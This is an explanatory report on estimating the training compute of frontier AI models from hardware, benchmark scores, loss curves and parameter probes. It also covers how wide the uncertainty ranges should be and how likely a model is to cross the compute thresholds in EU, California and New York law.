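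Grok 4 is the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew of Grok-3's training resources and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled them up. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the published estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57% utilisation, above the usual 30–50%. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶. If half of the hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, it would be 2.2 × 10²⁶. xAI could have reached the published figure by using faster 8-bit arithmetic, but it is quite possible that the true figure is half as large.

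Developers often apply reinforcement learning to a base model they have already released under another name, so an estimate must either include or exclude the base model's pretraining. Epoch AI includes it in its database totals. In the spending analysis, however, Epoch AI counted only the added training for o1, o3 and related models, because OpenAI had paid for the base model only once. It put this added training at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute.

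Epoch AI presumed that o3 was built on GPT-4o or a smaller version of it, and it lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the base was GPT-4o, training o3 took 3.8 to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the base included, and between 3.8 × 10²³ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP without it. The total is better for comparing o3 with other models, and the compute added after the base is better for working out how much OpenAI spent.

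### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When even the hardware is obscure, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from how well it does on tests. It begins with models whose compute it knows, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4, and collects their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA. For each benchmark it then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as scores approach the maximum. In its simplest form the curve is

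score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (x − m)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Turning it round gives the compute for a model with a known score:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

Suppose a benchmark has m = 24.5 and k = 1.5. A score of 80% then implies 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 90% implies 9.2 × 10²⁵, and 95% implies 2.9 × 10²⁶. Going from 90% to 95% more than triples the estimate, while going from 50% to 55% raises it by only 36%. A benchmark that the best models have nearly mastered is therefore almost useless for estimating their compute. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks, which limits the effect of any one inaccurate estimate.

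To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of some known models and tried to recover it from their scores:

| Model left out | True compute | Estimated compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
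| Llama 3.1 405B, with all other Llama 3 models also left out | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error, including two smaller Llama models, was a factor of 2.2 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0), which is respectable for a method that needs nothing from the developer. But the two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by a factor of 1.8 only because Epoch AI fitted the curves to different sets of models. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was the worst because the model was unusually efficient and scored like one with several times its compute. The leading closed models may be even more efficient, so the method could overestimate their compute too.

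Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but some bias remains because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. If efficiency triples in a year, the compute estimate for a model a year newer than those used to fit the curve will be three times too high. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the other models Epoch AI was estimating, so Epoch AI gave no figure for it. Epoch AI also does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer. It roughly estimates that reasoning reduces the pretraining compute needed by a factor of ten, so a curve fitted to older models could overestimate a reasoning model's pretraining compute by the same factor.

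The last step is to use anything known about the developer's resources. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with known hardware details and got 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up Inflection said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute to train Inflection-2.5, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the reported figure for the older Inflection-2, because the new model did better on a range of tests. That adjustment is questionable because a developer can improve a model without using more compute, as Epoch AI itself notes for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

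Cost can serve as a check in the same way. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million to $50 million buys 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The benchmark estimate is at the top of that range, which is consistent with Sonnet being more efficient than the models used to fit the curve, since the method would then overestimate its compute.

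Epoch AI tells researchers to leave benchmark-based estimates out of any study of how performance depends on compute, because the argument would be circular. For example, GPT-4.5 would sit close to the usual curve if it were plotted at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because Epoch AI used such curves to produce that estimate. If it were plotted at 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would sit well to the right of the curve, which would show that it had gained less than usual from its compute.

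### The leading models of 2026

Epoch AI's list of models to mid-2025 has no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro because they are reasoning models. It has no figure for GPT-4.1 either, and includes that model only because it outperformed GPT-4.5 at a time when OpenAI had more hardware. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 also reason before they answer, so the rule for reasoning models would leave their entries blank unless details of their hardware, cost or size come out. Grok models are more likely to have estimates because xAI and Elon Musk talk about their chips.

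Epoch AI's summary names Grok 4 as the largest known training run and links to data first released in September 2026. Either Epoch AI still had no higher figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos 5 or any other 2026 model, or nobody had updated the statement about Grok 4.

Blank entries also affect charts made from the database. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's data as of 26 November 2026, has no value for models without a compute figure, so they don't appear on a chart of training compute. Companies that discuss their hardware are therefore most prominent on such a chart, and its highest point may be well below the compute of the largest actual run.

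Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing it with other models rather than leave the entry blank. It lists Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Opus 4 is larger and so almost certainly took more, and that Opus 4 could be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It therefore gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Sonnet figure comes from benchmarks, and any error in it carries over to the Opus estimate.

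For GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the highest option on the form, so it gives no upper limit. If the model has 200 to 740 billion active parameters, as its recall of obscure facts suggests, one pass through 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual training compute is probably much higher, since open-weight developers were already using 30 to 45 trillion tokens.

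The document is more useful for deciding which compute to count. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, so its pretraining compute is separate from GPT-5's. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4 and other models to generate some of the training data, and the compute rule leaves out the compute used to do this. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data.

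### Nesov's figure for Mythos

Nesov estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain, over two and a half times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. He starts from electricity. A leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, and he assumes that it would devote 300 megawatts to its largest run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, or for 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which together have about the same speed. He also assumes that developers now pretrain in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives

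200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × (92 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This calculation estimates how much compute a company like Anthropic could have used, without any data about Mythos itself. Nesov attributes that amount to Mythos because he thinks earlier models were too small to make good use of it. At his ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, that much compute would train a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens. He thinks GPT-5.5 may be on the same scale. In an earlier comment, he put both models at about 10²⁷ FLOP and suggested that Mythos might have only 800 billion active parameters, to make it cheaper to run.

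This estimate is hard to reconcile with Nesov's doubt that Anthropic used more than four times as much pretraining compute for Mythos as for Opus 4. Four times Epoch AI's figure for Opus 4 is 6 × 10²⁶, less than half of his estimate for Mythos, and four times the top of Epoch AI's range is still only 8 × 10²⁶. But Epoch AI's figure is little more than an educated guess, so the conflict doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

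Checking whether Anthropic had enough chips is a better test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The table shows how much training compute each could produce by devoting all of that power to a single 90-day run, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Most compute in 90 days | Share needed for 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
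|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 27% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 36% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 42% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 69% |

A 36% share would be high for Anthropic, which also had to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for all research and training. With 8-bit arithmetic, the share drops to 18%, which is much more plausible. Nesov's figure is therefore possible, but it depends on his assumption of 8-bit training. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same 200,000 H100s would have performed 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

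A ceiling of this kind can rule out very high estimates, but it is little help in estimating how far below the ceiling a model lies. GPT-5's estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, is less than 1% of what OpenAI's chips could have done in 90 days at the end of 2025.

In 2025, You was more cautious than Nesov. He told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and he didn't expect one until 2027. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and he thought that tying up around half of them for three months would be irresponsible. But Epoch AI estimates that 200,000 H100s were only 11% of OpenAI's computing power by December 2025, so a run on this scale in 2026 would no longer have been irresponsible. Outsiders can still only infer whether any company completed one.

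### Whether loss curves constrain compute

Outsiders got a new kind of evidence in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's base models predict text they haven't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt this measure, the pretraining loss, as a shared basis for safety standards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with a similar curve for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

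Loss falls as training compute rises, so a model's loss might be used to estimate its compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

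To turn that into compute, an outsider needs to know how much of the loss further training can remove. Even a perfect model can't predict every token, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily measure that minimum for its private code. In the version of the Chinchilla formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, meaning the part above the minimum. A drop of 0.1, which takes less than eight months at the new pace, would then require very different increases in compute depending on the starting point:

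| Reducible loss before the drop | After the drop | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 49 times |

This also assumes that OpenAI changed nothing except the scale of training, which is unlikely. The LessWrong user gw objected to METR's presentation on these grounds in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained several larger models in quick succession. GPT-5.5, known before its release as Spud, appeared at about the time of the break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as the product of two years of research. If so, more compute and better methods both lowered the loss, and the curve can't show how much each contributed. gw offers this as the default explanation, not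 as an established fact, and it fits the timing well.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An estimate based only on loss would miss whatever compute produced that improvement.

Loss data can help show whether two models share the same pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have equal loss on the same text, as one would expect if OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's pretraining, which Epoch AI and Nesov had both supposed. This isn't proof, since two separate runs could reach the same loss, but it supports counting that pretraining once when adding up OpenAI's compute. A clear drop in loss between two releases would instead suggest new pretraining that needs its own estimate.

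## How wide should the uncertainty range be?

Published uncertainty ranges don't all mean the same thing. Epoch AI gives 80% ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time, meaning it expects the true value to fall inside them eight times in ten. The range for a model's size estimated from its recall of obscure facts is a 90% interval. The estimate based on GPT-4o's price and speed comes only with a remark that it could easily be off by a factor of two. An estimator has to convert such figures to the same confidence level before comparing or combining them.

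### Why the ranges are factors

The compute rule multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If the size estimate is double the true value, the compute estimate doubles too, whatever the model's size. Estimators therefore give ranges as factors. If an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right to within a factor of three, the true value lies between 1 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range. A range of plus or minus 6 × 10²⁵ would have the same top, but its bottom would be below zero.

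Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(compute) = log 6 + log N + log D

Estimators usually assume that the error in each logarithm follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, raising the factor for an 80% range to the power 1.28 gives the factor for a 90% range. For GPT-4.5, the hardware calculation gave an 80% range of a factor of about 1.8 either way. The 90% range is therefore a factor of about 2.2 either way, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

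If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it has a long upper tail in FLOP, so the mean is higher than the median. When the 90% interval is a factor of ten either way, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Adding up the medians for many models will therefore usually underestimate their total compute.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three labels, which it has defined as 90% intervals since June 2024. The last column applies each label to Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

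| Label | 90% interval | What usually earns it | Range around 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | The developer reported the figures, or the estimate needs only a minor assumption | 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | within 10 times | An important detail is ambiguous | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | within 31 times | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ |

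Guessing a large run's utilisation is a minor assumption, because the usual range of 30–50% is within a factor of 1.3 of its middle. MedBERT, a small medical language model, gets the "Likely" label because its developers reported training it for a week on one chip but didn't report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

GPT-4's label is "Speculative", and its range runs from less than the compute of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama to more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The leaked chip count and training time gave a much narrower range, 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that assumes the leak was right. The label's range is wider because the leak could be wrong, and because "Speculative" is the only label for estimates less certain than a factor of ten.

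The label on a database entry describes the least certain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are blank. Suppose a developer announces a model's training compute but not its size. With the size blank, the entry would be "Confident". If someone then entered a wild guess for the size, the entry would become "Speculative", although the compute was as certain as before. A researcher who needs the uncertainty in the compute alone should therefore look at how Epoch AI obtained that figure.

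Epoch AI labels the compute figures in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP as either "high-precision" or "low-precision." It lists both Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels the Inflection-2 figure high-precision because Inflection announced it and the Inflection-2.5 figure low-precision because Epoch AI inferred it.

### How errors combine

Suppose an estimator knows a model's size to within a factor of three and its token count to within a factor of three, both as 90% intervals. In the worst case the compute is off by a factor of nine. But for that to happen, both guesses have to be at the edge of their ranges and wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, that is unlikely, and the 90% interval for compute is narrower:

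(log F)² = (log a)² + (log b)² + 2r × (log a) × (log b)

Here a and b are the factors for size and tokens, F is the factor for compute, and r is the correlation between the two errors. With a and b both equal to three:

| Correlation between the errors | Compute known to within | When this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.0 times | The estimator has a rough idea of the total compute |
| 0 | 4.7 times | Size and tokens come from unrelated evidence |
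| 0.5 | 6.7 times | Both figures come partly from the same source |
| 1 | 9 times | The estimator calculates tokens from size with a fixed ratio |

A negative correlation between model size and training tokens narrows the range. If the developer's chips limit total compute, a larger model must have been trained on fewer tokens, so an error in one estimate partly cancels an error in the other.

The same arithmetic narrows the compute range estimated from GPT-5.5's recall of obscure facts. That range spanned a factor of 37 because it paired the lowest model size with the lowest share of active parameters, and the highest size with the highest share. The size was uncertain by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and the share by a factor of 1.9. If the errors are independent and both ranges are 90% intervals, the combined 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.8 in either direction, so its top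 is about 14 times its bottom.

### A Monte Carlo estimate

The formula works only when the estimator multiplies the inputs together. It can't handle an input that has to be added, such as reinforcement learning, or a firm upper limit. For these, estimators use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer tries out many random combinations of inputs:

1. List every quantity that affects the total, including those the basic rule leaves out.
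2. Give each one a range and a shape, such as a bell curve in logarithms.
3. Decide which quantities tend to be high or low together.
4. Draw a random value for each quantity and calculate the compute. Repeat this, say, 100,000 times.
5. Discard any result that contradicts something known, such as a run too large for the developer's chips.
6. Put the remaining results in order. The middle one is the best estimate, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.
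7. Run the simulation again with one input fixed at its middle value, to see how much the interval narrows.

In the GPT-5.5 example, the token range is illustrative and runs from about what open-weight developers use to several times more. The range for reinforcement learning is the one Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5.

| Input | 90% range | Share of the total uncertainty | Interval for compute if this input were known exactly |
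|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.5 to 15 trillion | 53% | 3.0 times |
| Training tokens | 30 to 120 trillion | 19% | 4.2 times |
| Active share | 4.3% to 15.7% | 17% | 4.3 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% to 200% of pretraining | 11% | 4.5 times |

If the errors are independent, these inputs give an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% interval from about 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁷, a factor of 4.9 either way. The total parameter count contributes most to the width of the interval. Because the formula adds the squares of the uncertainties, the most uncertain input affects the width far more than the others, and an input known to within a factor of 1.3 has almost no effect. Excluding results that exceed the compute OpenAI had would barely change these figures, since its chips at the end of 2025 could have done about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, well above the top of the interval.

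Assuming that active parameters and training tokens are independent affects the width of the interval more than some of the inputs do. Developers probably use more tokens to train models with more active parameters. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the interval widens from a factor of 4.9 in either direction to a factor of about 6.4.

When training compute is estimated from hardware, the chip count is usually the largest source of uncertainty. If we use Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size and training time, and assume utilisation of 30–50%, the chip count accounts for 57% of the uncertainty, training time for 25% and utilisation for 18%. When a closed model's cluster size is guesswork, refining the utilisation estimate is hardly worth the effort.

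### GPT-4o by four routes

More people have estimated GPT-4o's size than that of most closed models, and the published figures differ by a factor of more than six.

| Evidence | Figure | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Price and speed (Erdil) | 200 billion | 100 to 400 billion |
| Dylan Patel's comparison with DeepSeek-V3 | about 600 billion | none |
| Memorised texts (Nikolić) | at least 111 billion | lower bound only |
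| Recall of obscure facts, first version | 720 billion | 241 billion to 2.1 trillion |
| Recall of obscure facts, revised version | 390 billion | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |

The last two rows come from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). The figure of 390 billion comes from putting GPT-4o's revised score of 0.654 into the fitted line: 10^((0.654 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159).

Every figure in the table is meant to count total parameters, though Patel didn't specify total or active, so none of the gaps comes from comparing total parameters with active ones.

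The lower bound of 111 billion parameters doesn't conflict with any of the other figures. For mixture-of-experts models of known size, Nikolić's valid bounds were between 11% and 60% of the true total. If GPT-4o is a mixture-of-experts model and its bound falls in the same range, it has between 185 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which fits all four other figures. If it is dense, Nikolić's point estimate of 139 billion should be right to within a factor of two, so any figure above about 280 billion would conflict with it.

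The two figures from recall differ only because Li changed the questions and the scoring. Since they aren't independent measurements, the revised figure should replace the first rather than be averaged with it.

The remaining gap, between 200 and 600 billion, may not be a real disagreement. Although 600 billion is outside Erdil's factor of two, "could easily be off by a factor of 2" isn't a 90% interval. If Erdil meant that the true size had about a two-in-three chance of being within that range, the 90% interval would extend by a factor of 3.1 either way, from 64 to 630 billion, which just includes 600 billion.

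Both could also be nearly right about what they observed, because GPT-4o may be sparser than GPT-4. Erdil scaled down GPT-4 to reach his estimate of 200 billion parameters, so the estimate depends on GPT-4o having about the same share of its parameters active. A sparser model of the same total size can be faster and cheaper. Erdil later calculated that a model as large and sparse as DeepSeek-V3 would have comfortably fitted GPT-4o's speed and price.

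The estimates may be for different models, since OpenAI has sold more than one version of GPT-4o. Erdil used GPT-4o's price and speed in December 2024, while Li and Nikolić tested the model later through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models. There is no evidence that the size changed between versions, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out.

Combining the price and recall estimates gives a narrower range than either alone. They rely on different evidence, so their errors may well be independent. Their 90% intervals extend by factors of 3.1 and 3.2 in either direction, and the combined estimate is about 280 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of about 120 to 630 billion. The training compute is still very uncertain, because the share of parameters active for each token is unknown.

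### Tests against later disclosure

An estimator's 90% intervals are well calibrated if about nine in ten contain the true value. The best test would use closed models for which somebody published a range before the developer disclosed the true value. Grok-1 and Grok-2 are natural candidates because xAI offered both as closed models before releasing their weights, in March 2024 and August 2025 respectively. Anyone can now score estimates published before those releases.

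Two models from one company are far too few to judge calibration. An estimator whose 90% intervals contained the truth only 60% of the time would still get both right 36% of the time. It would take about 20 models to tell 90% coverage from 70%, since the expected number of misses would then be two versus six. Nobody has a record that long of size estimates for closed models.

The clearest success so far is for width, not size, where OpenAI confirmed all five of Carlini and colleagues' measurements.

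Li's results allow two rougher checks, using models whose sizes are listed by others but not by Li. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro scored 0.635, which implies 296 billion parameters on the revised line. Nikolić lists it at 1 trillion, 3.4 times as many. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.589, which implies 152 billion, but it has about 670 billion, 4.4 times as many. Both sizes fall outside Li's interval, which is a factor of 3.2. Li could have looked up both sizes, so these weren't blind predictions, and two misses could be bad luck. But they show that the method can fail on models that weren't used to fit the line.

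The 100 entries for which Li lists a model's size allow a larger check, though some are for the same model with reasoning on and off. The estimate is within a factor of 3.2 of the true size for 86 of them, close to the intended 90%. But seven estimates are off by more than a factor of six, all of them too low, while a bell curve with the same 90% interval would produce about one error that large.

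A simulation should use a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The upper tail should be heavier still for a closed model that often refuses to answer, because its refusals could produce a very low estimate even if the model is very large.

### Why stated ranges may be too narrow

Li's check on 100 entries also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it covers only models like those used to build the method. Li warns that estimates above about 1 trillion parameters are less certain than the interval indicates. A test on smaller models can't measure how quickly the errors grow at larger sizes.

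Refitting Li's line to different groups of models gives some idea of how wide the range should be. The line fitted to dense and mixture-of-experts models together puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters. A line fitted to the mixture-of-experts models alone gives 5.5 trillion, and one fitted to the dense models alone gives about 7.0 trillion. The combined estimate is lower because the dense models in the sample are mostly small, the mixture-of-experts models are mostly large, and the mixture-of-experts models score slightly better for their size, which makes the combined line too steep. Li kept the combined line because the mixture-of-experts line was no more accurate on models of known size. That is a fair reason for models within the tested range, but it doesn't show which line is better for a model three times the size of the largest one tested.

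Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when they share a source. The average of four independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 3, is accurate to within a factor of about 1.7. If all four depend on the same leak and their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.8, the average is accurate only to within a factor of about 2.8, hardly better than a single estimate.

Thompson's tables, for example, estimate that OpenAI's o1 has about 200 billion parameters, and he calls Erdil's matching figure "a useful external check". But Erdil was estimating the size of GPT-4o, and his figure is an eighth of the leaked size of GPT-4. The agreement would be a check only if the two models were the same size and Thompson hadn't relied on the same leak.

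Thompson's usual ranges are also narrow. When he lists a size of 2 trillion parameters, he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with the factor-of-two band that he attributes to Epoch AI. That factor comes from Erdil's remark about a single estimate. Epoch AI's narrowest label is a factor of three, which it reserves for models whose details are mostly public.

The range should also be wider because estimators choose their method, often after seeing its results. Li's revised paper recalculates GPT-5.5's size with penalties for wrong answers from zero to two points, with and without the floor at zero. The results range from 972 billion to 4.9 trillion parameters. The lowest deserve little weight because they come from scoring rules that fit the open-weight models poorly. But even among rules that explain at least 90% of the variation in scores, the estimates range from 2.2 to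 4.9 trillion.

Li dropped the penalty, which prevents deliberate tuning of that setting, but other choices are less visible. The first version reported the higher of the scores with reasoning on and off, which tends to push estimates up. Excluding outliers leaves models that fit the trend more closely than the next closed model may.

Uncertainty about the choice of method moderately widens the range for a compute estimate. The first version, the replication and the revised version gave sizes for GPT-5.5 that differed by more than a factor of six. If that spread is a fair guide to the uncertainty from the choice of method, the interval for size grows from a factor of 3.2 either way to about 4.4, and the interval for compute grows from 4.9 to 6.3, before any allowance for correlated inputs or heavy tails. The first version had known faults, so the spread may overstate this uncertainty. Still,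 when both size and tokens are inferred, a factor of ten either way, which Epoch AI labels "Likely", is a more realistic range for compute than a factor of three.

### What a wide range can still show

A range from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate can be useful, depending on the question. Even the "Speculative" range for GPT-4 stops at 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which rules out the early guess of 17 trillion parameters, since training a model of that size would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of ten corresponds to about 17 months of growth, and an estimate that uncertain can still place a model in the right generation.

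Estimates with wide ranges can also be used to compare models, with a stated chance of being wrong. Suppose one model's estimated compute is four times another's. If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of three and their errors are independent, there is about a 93% chance that the first model used more compute. If each is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the chance is about 76%.

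In trends across many models, independent errors largely average out. If 100 estimates are each good to within a factor of ten, their average (in logarithms) is good to within a factor of about 1.3. An error common to all the estimates doesn't shrink as more models are added. If every estimate for 2026 assumed half the true number of tokens, the trend would be too low by a factor of two for that year, and the error couldn't be detected from the scatter between models.

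An explicit range also keeps compatible estimates from appearing to contradict each other. For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the hardware method gives 2.6 × 10²⁶. But in Epoch AI's tests on known models, the benchmark method was off by up to a factor of five, so its range for GPT-4.5 extends to 3.2 × 10²⁶ and includes the hardware estimate.

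## Can an outside estimate show that a model crosses a legal threshold?

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. An outside estimate can show that a model is very likely above the threshold, but only if the estimate is well above it. The estimate has no legal force of its own, because these duties depend on the compute the developer actually used.

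### The thresholds and what they count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this threshold. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can also change the threshold.

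California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also use it.

| Law | Line | Status | What counts as training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
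| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Enacted in September 2025 | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California |

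Compute alone doesn't trigger most of the state duties. Most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York originally used compute to define a large developer, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state replaced this with California's revenue test.

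The EU's count is broader than the 6 × N × D rule. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer threw away. But it leaves out failed experiments, safety testing, and the training of any larger model the new one was trained to imitate.

These details can decide a close case. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU line. Suppose also that 1 trillion of those tokens are the best quarter of 4 trillion that the developer generated with another model, which has 200 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all 4 trillion took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including this brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even an outsider who knew the trained model's exact size and token count would have wrongly placed it under the line.

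*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would exclude synthetic data from the count, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which text in a dataset was written by a model. The study acknowledges that the Act's preamble includes synthetic data.

### The chance that a model is over the line

If the error in an estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true compute is above a legal line is

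chance = 1 − Φ(1.645 × log(T ÷ M) ÷ log F)

T is the legal threshold, M is the median estimate, and F is the factor in the estimate's 90% interval. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that as the median and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, T ÷ M is 2, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.301. If the interval is a factor of ten, log F is 1 and the value in the brackets is 0.495. The share of a bell curve above that value is the chance that the model crosses the threshold, about 31%. The table gives the chance for each of Epoch AI's confidence labels and for three higher estimates.

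| Label | Estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ | Estimate of 10²⁶ | Estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ | Estimate of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 15% | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 31% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 37% | 50% | 70% | 86% |

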